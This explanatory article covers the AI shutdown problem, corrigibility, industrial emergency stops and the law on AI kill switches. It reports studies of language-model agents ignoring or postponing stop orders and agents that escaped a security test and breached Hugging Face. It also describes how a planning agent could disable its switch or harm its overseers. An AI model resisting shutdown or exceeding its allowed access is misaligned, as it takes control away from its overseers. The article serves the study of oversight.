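# Why a machine would be programmed against being switched off: stop provisions, failure-proof strategies and unfinished tasks

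## What it means for a machine to be against being switched off

The shutdown problem is how to design a machine that does its work well and still stops when someone tells it to. Designers usually give a machine that works unattended a stop provision, which is a device, rule or trained behaviour that lets someone halt it before it finishes. They also design the machine to finish despite obstacles, and a stop order (the signal or message to halt) is itself an obstacle to finishing. Shutdown resistance is behaviour that prevents, delays or ignores a stop order, whatever its cause.

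The standard example is a robot that fetches coffee. Someone in an office sends it to the coffee machine down the corridor, and a passer-by can switch it off on the way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the example in a 2019 book as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*).

The robot is an agent, or goal-directed system, which means it chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve an objective, or behaves as if it did. A utility function represents the objective by giving every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Coffee on the desk might get 1 and everything else 0. These numbers don't depend on whether the robot is on or off, or whether the passer-by had a good reason to reach for the switch. The robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, such as waiting at a closed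 door or filling the cup at the coffee machine.

Researchers often model choices that unfold over time as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next (which depend only on the present state and action), and rewards. An MDP for the coffee robot would have states such as "in the corridor", "at the desk with coffee" and "switched off". Suppose each trip carries a one-in-twenty chance that somebody presses the switch. No action leads out of the switched-off state, so a robot that is switched off before delivering the coffee never collects the reward. Staying on is then an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps to reach another goal. In a comment thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell presented a model of this kind to other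 AI researchers and argued that the robot's best policy includes disabling the person who might switch it off.

Thornley, a philosopher, defines being "against" shutdown by an agent's choices, so the definition doesn't require the agent to have feelings. Suppose an agent can leave its stop button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. It expects a press with probability *g* if it leaves the button alone, a lower probability *f* if it tries to prevent the press, and a higher probability *h* if it tries to cause one. An agent that would reliably try to prevent the press is shutdown-averse in that state, and one that would reliably try to cause it is shutdown-seeking. Readers who dislike talk of machines wanting things can read "wants" as "acts like it wants" throughout, as a chess program acts like it wants checkmate. Shutdown resistance is broader than shutdown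 aversion because it also includes leaving the button alone and then continuing to work after someone has pressed it.

### Three sources of resistance

The simplest reason a machine resists being switched off is that its designer built it to. The maker of the coffee robot may not want a knock from a passing trolley to end a delivery, and so build a switch that responds only to a three-second press, which requires no planning by the robot.

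Designers of software agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, have a stronger motive, because anyone can forge a text stop order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks whose data and code files contained a hidden message that a human overseer wanted an emergency halt. Stopping was the wrong response. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of 32 planted messages, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B stopped on none. A developer has good reason to train an agent to disregard such messages, which means deliberately building in resistance to some stop orders.

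A robot without any such protection can reach the same behaviour by planning. If its model of the building includes the passer-by and the switch, its search for the route most likely to deliver the coffee will favour one that avoids him, even though nobody programmed it to avoid anyone. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two others, describes this kind of resistance as "not caused by a built-in instinct". It follows from maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, hold that almost any utility function gives an agent this incentive. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how far the argument reaches, objecting that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that self-preservation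 can serve one of them without serving the whole set.

Training can also make the robot resist being switched off, even if it does no planning about the switch. Suppose the designers train it by trial and error, reward every coffee delivery and never interrupt a run. The rewards strengthen whatever the robot was doing when it made the delivery, which was always carrying on with the task. If it receives a stop order on its first working day, it will have met nothing similar in training and may keep going.

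Language-model agents are a good place to look for this because developers commonly reward them for completing tasks. In their main experiment, Biyani and colleagues inserted a stop order partway through transcripts of agents working on programming tasks and recorded what each of seven models did next. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the order was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. In 12.0% of the non-compliant responses on the software repairs, the model gave the task priority, and in another 14.4% it argued that the work was nearly finished. In about half, it gave no reason. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that the order was genuine and still asked for a postponement because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

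These figures are consistent with a learned habit of finishing tasks, but they don't establish one. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be the cause of what it does, and a model that had worked out that stopping would spoil its task might give the same reasons. On the command-line tasks, the most common stated reason (38.6%) was that the order looked suspicious, which is closer to a guard against forgery than to an attachment to the work.

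The remedy depends on the source of the resistance. If a designer put in a protection against being switched off, a designer can take it out. If the machine resists as part of a plan to complete its task, the resistance should disappear when avoiding the switch no longer helps the task, but it may return in a new form as soon as the machine has another way to avoid the switch. If the resistance is a trained habit, it could persist even where it helps nothing, and the obvious thing to try is different training.

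None of the three needs a fear of death. The 2019 debate took place beneath an article whose subtitle, quoted in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, pointed out that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. Russell's robot likewise has "no built-in survival instinct" and avoids the switch only so that it can deliver the coffee. The subtitle does identify a real difference from animals, though, because once the coffee is on the desk, nothing in the model gives the robot a further reason to stay on.

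### From the power switch to the shutdown problem

The worry about switching machines off is nearly as old as the digital computer, but the early writers were not thinking of a machine that resists. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for the BBC Third Programme, Alan Turing (1951) supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but worried that humans would feel humbled even so. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, written at about the same time, he did expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but he did not explain how they would get past the switch. Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that when a machine works faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn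 it off". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener answered the reassurance that people can always turn a learning machine off with "But can we?", since an off switch helps only someone who knows that the danger point has come. He came closest to the present subject in a passage on slavery in the 1960 essay, where he wrote that owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

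Soares and colleagues turned the worry into a design problem in 2015. The version now in common use is Thornley's, which asks for an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The second clause is needed because an agent could satisfy the first by hiding its button. The ban on causing a press is needed because, as Soares and colleagues explain, an agent whose utility function scores shutdown highly enough, and who cannot reach the button itself, might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it. The third clause excludes agents that are safe only because they are useless. Thornley worries that if these are the only agents people can reliably stop, developers may choose to build useful ones that nobody can stop.

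Thornley argues that a shutdown button is needed because nobody has a dependable way to build an agent that always does what people want. Such an agent would stop whenever they wanted it to and would not need a button. Developers produce the most capable systems by a vast automated process of trial and error, and have little idea what goes on inside the result. People's wishes may also change, and an agent built to serve the old ones might be hard to redirect. The button is a fallback for those cases, although his theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to interfere with it.

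Many capable systems don't raise the problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which has no information about the people who could shut it down and can't affect whether they succeed. In his definition, *f*, *g* and *h* are equal for MuZero, because the chance of a shutdown is the same whether it moves a knight or a bishop. What MuZero wants, if it wants anything, makes no difference. He contrasts it with an imaginary agent, Robot, that has a goal, knows that people could shut it down and can interfere with their doing so. Whether Robot shuts down depends partly on what it wants. Soares and colleagues make the same distinction. They say it is easy to make a simple agent halt at the press of a button, but harder when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, persuading the programmers not to press it, or building another agent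 that has no button.

A power switch acts on a machine from outside, whereas a stop order in words takes effect only if the system acts on it. A language-model agent with no access to any switch can therefore still fail the first clause by carrying on after it is told to stop. Biyani and colleagues measured this failure by scoring replies to a stop order. They did not test for attempts to disable a stop provision, so their results bear on the first clause and hardly at all on the second. How a model responds to stop messages may not predict whether it would tamper with a switch.

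### Wider and narrower versions

Soares and colleagues regard shutdown as a crude form of correction. Their larger aim is a "corrigible" agent, which tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates new systems. A coffee robot that stops on command but doesn't report a loose wire in its stop button could satisfy all of Thornley's clauses and still fall short of corrigibility.

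Within that aim the 2015 paper treats the shutdown problem as a miniature, small enough for mathematics. A solution there is a utility function that

- rewards shutting down when someone presses the button,
- gives no incentive to prevent the press,
- gives no incentive to cause it,
- favours building new agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too, and
- otherwise pursues the ordinary task.

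Thornley's three clauses include all of this except the condition on new agents. Thorstad's summary of the literature presents the four demands of corrigibility as the original shutdown problem, although Soares and colleagues distinguish the two.

Thorstad's own version requires less. His agent shuts down on request in circumstances *C*, does not try to prevent such requests in circumstances *C*, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *C* can be specified in different ways, since different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. Because Thorstad is examining the argument that AI threatens human survival, he uses *C* for circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because he sees nothing wrong with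 an agent that encourages its own shutdown when it is about to do something catastrophic.

The definition determines what counts as evidence. A model that ignores a stop order to finish a software repair fails Thornley's first clause but not Thorstad's catastrophic version. Thorstad's version is reasonable if the question is whether AI could destroy humanity, but much less so for an operator who needs to know whether the stop provision works. The blank for circumstances is also a problem, because someone has to judge whether those circumstances hold. If the agent is the judge and wrongly believes its plan is harmless, it will also conclude that the order doesn't apply, even though people would badly want it to stop. Lifting the ban on causing a stop is easy to accept for an agent that reports its own fault and asks its operators to switch it off, but it would also permit an agent to do damage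 until its operators switched it off.

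## Why designers build in a stop, and when stopping is safe

Designers fit machines with a stop mainly because they cannot foresee everything that might go wrong. In March 2019, days after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the type before anyone had established the cause. The fault lay in how flight-control software interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) collects similar cases from two centuries of engineering and law.

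A machine can also need stopping even when it does exactly what its owners told it to. Australia's automated "robodebt" system issued false debt notices until the government abandoned the method behind them. An instruction that was right when it was given can become wrong later, as in Wiener's bottle factory, or when the person who ordered the coffee has gone home. A machine that works properly and has sound instructions can still endanger a bystander, as an escalator does when it catches someone's clothing.

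Designers often have to build in a stop. In 1893, the US Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes. Today, a manufacturer that follows the international emergency-stop standard is presumed to conform to the EU's Machinery Directive, according to a summary of ISO (2015).

None of this settles how a machine should respond to a stop order, because cutting the power at once is right for some machines and about the worst thing to do for others.

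### The emergency stop

The red stop button on a factory machine follows ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must always be available and override every other function of the machine. The stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as a mechanism for releasing a trapped person. The 1996 edition already contained this rule, and its diagram shows the stop being reset before anyone can restart the machine.

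The override gives a stop priority over unfinished work. A metal press stops regardless of how many parts it has left to stamp, and Thornley's first clause requires the same of an agent.

The ISO standard treats the emergency stop as a complement to other measures, not as the main protection. It excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

How the power goes off is a separate choice. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the robot-arm manufacturer Universal Robots explains in *Stop Categories*:

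- **Category 0:** remove the power immediately.
- **Category 1:** bring the machine to rest under control, then remove the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to rest under control and leave the power on.

The type of stop matters to anyone standing near a robot arm. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop the arm stays on the path until it stands still, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In the IRC5 robot controller manual's section *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a category 1 stop uses the motors to brake and removes their power after about one second. Some machines coast when they lose power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns operators to keep everyone out of the area until the movement has ended.

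An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the machine's risks, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. Category 0 does not depend on the controller, and Universal Robots uses it when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. Category 1 needs the motors and controller to keep working a moment longer, so a designer may let even a factory machine finish something before it loses power, even if only its own braking.

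### Cutting the power to a reactor

A chemical plant may have much more to finish. Suppose two chemicals are reacting in a tank and giving off heat. A pump sends cold water through a jacket around the tank, and a stirrer mixes the contents so that the heat reaches the wall. The water removes heat as fast as the reaction produces it, so the temperature stays level. Then somebody cuts the power to the whole plant.

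1. The pump and the stirrer stop. The reaction continues, because it runs on chemicals that are already in the tank.
2. The heat that the water used to carry away stays in the tank, and the temperature rises.
3. Warmer chemicals react faster, so the tank produces more heat than before and warms more quickly still.
4. Liquid boils or gas forms, and the pressure climbs until a relief valve opens or the tank bursts.

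A calculation with invented but reasonable numbers shows how little time there is. Suppose the tank holds five tonnes of liquid, each kilogram takes 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree, and the reaction gives off 100 kilowatts. Without cooling, the temperature starts rising at 0.6°C a minute. By a common rule of thumb, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10°C rise, so the first 10°C take about 12 minutes, the next 10°C about 6 and the next about 3. If the chemicals never ran out, the calculated temperature would become infinite after about 24 minutes.

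Perez makes the general point that stopping a plant suddenly can cause a release, because its normal operation is what keeps the hot, pressurised chemicals under control. Operators avoid this by shutting the plant down in a set order. In the imagined tank, they would close the valve that lets in fresh chemicals, keep the pump and stirrer going until the reaction has died down and the contents have cooled, let out any remaining pressure, and only then switch off. The tank would then be in a safe state, a condition in which a halted machine does no further harm. US law similarly requires a federal court that halts a dangerous workplace operation to let it end "in a safe and orderly manner".

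Power can also be lost by accident, so designers try to make equipment fail-safe, meaning that a fault leads to a safe state. A spring might close the feed valve when the electrical signal holding it open disappears, and another might open a gravity-fed supply of cooling water. Process engineers call the automatic part of this protection a safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, logic and shutdown valves, and it acts when a measurement such as pressure crosses a threshold. In a common design, it also acts when power or the signal is lost. Perez notes that this is the dominant industry practice, although the relevant standard, IEC 61511, does not require it.

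Plants combine automatic shutdown with other safeguards, from operators answering alarms to relief valves and physical containment, because any of them can fail. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensate problem, and a release of toxic methyl mercaptan killed four workers. In 2017, the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant went into a failed safe state and shut the plant down, which led investigators to find malware, later named Triton, written to reprogram those controllers.

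### Stops that did harm

A stopped machine can still be dangerous. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following railway instructions, switched off its electrical breakers. With the engine off, air leaked from the brakes, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

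Those involved had tried to stop first the train and then the fire, but the train needed a running engine to stay in place. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on how crews must secure a parked train, because the decision to stop it had not been the problem.

Driverless cars have a similar problem, because stopping immediately may leave a car in the way, while pulling over requires it to keep moving. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a safe state, but it depends on the car correctly detecting what is around and under it.

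### From the escalator to the AI agent

Perez compares four kinds of system by what anyone can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The escalator is the easy case because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe.

A stop button can still fail to protect people if nobody presses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened round his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press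 them and make riders fall.

A process plant must be shut down in an orderly way, so trained people control the stop, but they may not be the ones who notice the danger. California changed its rules for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Any refinery employee in the state now has the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one.

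A train that stops on a railway line is in the path of the next one. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 therefore required the guard of a stalled train to walk at least three-quarters of a mile back down the line and lay detonators, small charges that went off under the wheels of the following train. Its driver then had to stop. If he received no further signal, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal, much as a fail-safe plant stops when it loses a signal.

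On modern trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform because people can get out safely there. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them so. They saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

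An AI agent can pose all of these difficulties at once. Its model produces text, a separate program turns that text into actions, and the two often run on different firms' computers. Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene, none of which stops everything.

| Where someone intervenes | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
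| Access to a tool or service | The program, by retrying or using another tool | Deployer |
| The server running the program | The program, if it starts again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The servers running the model | The program, with requests already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Work on chips already sold, since export controls cover acquisition and not operation | Chip maker or regulator |
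| The power supply | Effects on outside systems | Utility or data centre |

Stopping an agent does not recall the messages it has sent or the payments it has made. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs people need to find out what happened.

How much trouble this causes depends on the deployment. A company that runs its own agent on its own model and servers controls most of the items in the table. When control is spread out, the people who can stop an attack may not know where it comes from. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped a security test compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

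Perez's other reason for putting AI agents in a class of their own is that they can work against a stop, whereas a train resists only through momentum. But he also points out that the program carrying out a model's instructions is conventional software, so an operator can halt it by revoking a password or closing an account, whatever the model writes. This works as long as the agent can't reach those controls. Some agents stop too readily, and one shut itself down at the request of a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

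### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To find out what stops AI systems in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. For each incident, he asked whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. He used 80 incidents to develop these questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them for the remaining 1,400 without access to each other's answers. He settled disagreements using rules he had fixed before he began resolving them, and judged many of the hardest cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

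Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. The other 241 break down as follows:

- 76 private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its product
- 58 orders from government agencies
- 41 court orders
- 34 cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers
- 32 technical cut-offs inside the system

Only the last group resembles a kill switch.

The 80% is not a failure rate for stop provisions, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. Perez also does not count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. For example, a Californian shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one running into a small child in 2016, but the incident counts as having no stop.

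Asking what could have been done is more informative, but the answers depend more on judgement. In 340 of the 972 cases, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Perez attributes 506 of these to missing legal authority and 126 to missing technology. For agentic systems, which pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision, missing technology was the more common reason, with 30 cases compared with 5 for missing authority.

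The figure of 506 is uncertain. The two models' labels for what had stopped a system matched in about 80% of incidents, but their labels for what could have stopped it matched in only about 60%, and Perez has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. The coding rules also counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, which raises the number. He re-examined 24 difficult or high-stakes cases in which the models' labels had matched, and changed five. The result for agentic systems is less affected by the deepfake rule, since most of the technical gaps there involve vehicles and robots, but it rests on 35 incidents and on a judgement of autonomy that was among the least reliable in the study.

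Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise taxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither incident clearly shows a system planning to resist shutdown. The taxi may have been driving to a better place to park, and faults in ordinary software often persist after the first repair.

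### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements on stopping in seven. The proportion depends on how one counts, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem. He left out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation, which may be more telling than the overall proportion. The other four mostly suspend a service or end someone's right to use it.

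Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide systems the Act classes as high-risk to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. A separate article requires the organisation using such a system to suspend it when there is reason to think it presents a risk. Public authorities have no power to operate the stop button, but they can take a dangerous system off the market, and the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

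South Korea gives officials more direct power. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can order developers, providers and users to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the Act only lets the science minister recommend that companies adopt the shutdown measures, so an agency could order the shutdown of a system that has no shutdown mechanism. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no institution to support it, would work in an emergency. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to halt a running system, though it funds research into how to implement the emergency shutdown. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or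 recall a system after a serious incident and lets the authorities demand a suspension.

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but its government has already caused a large shutdown. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu complained that the government had no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

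Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone rogue during a security test (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The bill has not become law. In late November Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the new year (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*).

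The draft dated 13 July would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing. They would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a "covered incident". Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction would count as such an incident unless it happened during testing, and so would unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million of damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

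Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who triggers them, what they shut off and when that is justified. The bill does say that the Secretary would give the order, but it is vaguer about when. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts as an incident, and the definition covers any system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include an agent that misunderstood a request and reorganized the wrong folder. The main restraint is that the order would have to be proportionate.

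The bill addresses the safety of the stop itself more fully than most laws in force. The Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's operating data and its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. But as Perez points out, the bill doesn't set the sequence for applying its measures, and the EU AI Act doesn't define the safe state it requires.

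That leaves the designer to fill in the details. If someone presses the coffee robot's button while it is in a fire door, it should probably clear the doorway and put down the hot cup, but it doesn't need to deliver the coffee. Safety steps are harder to separate from the task when a software agent is halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another. Halting at once could leave both databases unusable, yet completing the move is also the agent's task. If the agent decides for itself which steps are needed for safety, it can count the whole task among them. Its designer therefore has to specify in advance what it must finish before it may stop.

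## Machines designed to keep working through failures

Some machines do work that must not lapse even for a few seconds, so their designers try to make sure that nothing stops them. A ventilator in intensive care has a battery because the mains can fail while a patient depends on it to breathe. An airliner with electronic flight controls needs working flight computers until it is on the ground. A spacecraft arriving at a planet must fire its engine at a particular time or it will fly past.

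Engineers call a machine fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault. The choice between this and a fail-safe design depends on whether the machine can reach a safe state. An aircraft at cruising height, unlike a factory press, cannot safely stop.

Designers also make machines hard to stop because many stops are mistakes. Someone leans on a switch, a sensor gives a false reading, or an intruder sends a command. The machine may receive the same signal it would get from an operator with a good reason to stop it, so a protection against mistaken stops can easily block genuine ones.

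The usual protection against broken parts is redundancy. A machine can carry a spare of the same part, or a different part can take over the job, as when a coffee robot with a broken camera finds its way by counting the turns of its wheels. Neither makes the machine harder for an operator to switch off. Automatic restart sometimes does, because a supervising program that restarts a crashed software agent will also restart one that an operator has just shut down, unless it can distinguish a crash from a deliberate shutdown. A guarded switch, such as the coffee robot's three-second press or a lift-up cover, always makes switching off somewhat harder. Covers suit ordinary power switches better than emergency stops, because the emergency-stop standard requires that one action be enough and lifting a cover adds a second.

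### Cassini's engine burn at Saturn

Cassini, a spacecraft launched in 1997, reached Saturn on 30 June 2004. It had to fire its main engine for 96 minutes to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. Harwood (2004) reported in *Saturn Orbit Insertion is a time of nervous anticipation* that a burn of less than about 85 minutes would not have given a usable orbit.

A fault normally puts a spacecraft into safe mode. In the standard response described in NASA's *Fault Protection*, the spacecraft abandons its stored sequence of commands, switches off nonessential equipment and keeps a radio link open. Cassini would turn towards the Sun and wait for instructions, and engineers would need at least 48 hours to restore normal operations. Entering safe mode during the burn would have shut down the engine and might have lost the mission.

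NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the spacecraft, therefore wrote a "critical sequence" for the burn. The mission had only two others, for the launch and for relaying data from the Huygens probe. An account of JPL's general rules by Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, explains that a critical event must finish on time, and that the spacecraft's own safety has lower priority until it does. For the Saturn burn, this worked as follows:

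1. The sequence became active eight days beforehand, at the start of a quiet period with minimal spacecraft activity, according to the *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline*.
2. Engineers disabled every fault monitor that the burn did not need. These included the monitors on the radio and even on the main computer, because a separate computer that controlled the spacecraft's orientation could finish the burn alone.
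3. If one of the remaining monitors detected a fault, such as weak thrust, the spacecraft would halt the burn, try to fix the fault and return to the last good point it had recorded.
4. It would then resend the commands from that point and resume on its second engine about ten minutes later. The first engine would have needed at least two hours to cool.

The spacecraft had seven hours to complete the burn, so it could tolerate a short interruption, but any fault would have ended the scientific observations.

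In JPL's *Cassini Spacecraft At Saturn's Doorstep* (2004), programme manager Robert Mitchell summed up the spacecraft's instructions as "Don't stop, keep going until you've put in all 96 minutes of burn". He explained that a radio signal took 84 minutes to travel one way. A stop order sent in response to a problem would therefore have arrived at least 168 minutes after the problem began, when the 96-minute burn should have been over. The engineers lost almost nothing by making the burn hard to stop, because nobody on Earth could have made a well-informed decision to stop it in time. With the coffee robot, by contrast, the passer-by can see what the robot is doing and reach the switch in a second or two.

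Cassini went into orbit as planned. Before the burn, engineers had tested the sequence many times on a simulator, breaking components to see how it responded. Mitchell told Harwood that everything had worked, but he still worried about bugs nobody had found.

The protection was also narrow. Engineers decided in advance which stops the spacecraft should keep working through and for how long, and the same engineers would have sent any order to stop. A machine that works out its own protections has no such limits unless its designer adds them.

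### Planning against failures

A designer, or a planning program inside the machine, can treat protection as a choice among policies. Let *F* be the set of things that might go wrong, including combinations of them and the case in which nothing does. For each case *f* in *F*, let *P(f)* be its probability and *S(π, f)* the chance that policy *π* completes the task when *f* happens. One rule is to choose the policy with the highest overall chance of success:

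choose *π* to maximise Σ *P(f)* × *S(π, f)*, summed over every *f* in *F*

The other rule considers only the worst case. If *V(π, f)* is the value of the result, it is:

choose *π* to maximise the smallest *V(π, f)* over all *f* in *F*

The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive for rare failures that nobody has data on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that any of three independent events can end a robot's coffee delivery: a battery fault (5%), a lost connection to the building's network (3%) or an operator's stop (2%). Without backups, the delivery succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 90.3%. If the designer adds perfect backups for the battery and the connection, only the operator can end the delivery, and the probability of success rises to 98%. If the robot also prevents the operator from using its switch, the probability rises to 100%.

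The last two percentage points come entirely from deliveries that the operator wanted to stop. The formula contains nothing to distinguish an operator from a flat battery, and the guard comes out ahead only because whoever set up the problem counted a stop as a failure. Other ways of scoring the same three plans give different answers:

| Plan | Stop counted as a failure | Only deliveries with no stop ordered | Stopping on request counted as a success |
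|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.3% | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| Backups for battery and connection | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Backups and a guarded switch | 100% | 100% | 98% |

When the designer looks only at deliveries in which nobody orders a stop, the guard adds nothing. The two better plans tie, and even a small cost, such as the second it takes to close a cover over the switch, would make the guarded plan worse. If stopping on request counts as a success, the guarded plan loses the 2% of cases in which the robot should have stopped. (That column assumes that an unguarded robot always stops properly when told to.)

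The tie is less exact when the failures are not independent. Operators often stop a robot because they have noticed something wrong with it. Suppose every stop in the example happens because the operator sees the battery overheating. The battery still fails in 5 of every 100 deliveries, but the operator stops the robot in 2 of those 5. Among the 98 deliveries with no stop, the battery fails in only 3, or about 3.1%. A designer who judged plans on those deliveries alone would undervalue the second battery.

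The worst-case rule also ranks the guarded switch first. If a delivered coffee is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and the three failures are considered one at a time, the plain plan fails in all three cases and the plan with backups fails when the operator stops the robot. The guarded plan delivers the coffee in every case, so its worst result is 1, while the worst result of each other plan is 0. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, the guarded plan would rank first even if the operator stopped the robot only once in a million deliveries.

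### Why no plan survives every failure

If *F* also includes a ceiling collapse that crushes the robot under all three plans, the worst result of every plan is 0. The worst-case rule can then no longer rank the plans, and it rates a robot with a spare battery no higher than one without. The rule based on overall chances can still rank them. If the ceiling collapses in 0.1% of deliveries, the three figures become 90.2%, 97.9% and 99.9%.

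One common fix is to score each plan by its regret, which is how far its result falls short of the best any available plan could achieve under the same failure. Every plan does equally badly under the ceiling, so they all have zero regret there, and the rule can again rank them by the other failures. But it also ranks the guarded switch first again. Changing the decision rule does not solve the problem with the switch as long as *F* still includes the stop as a failure.

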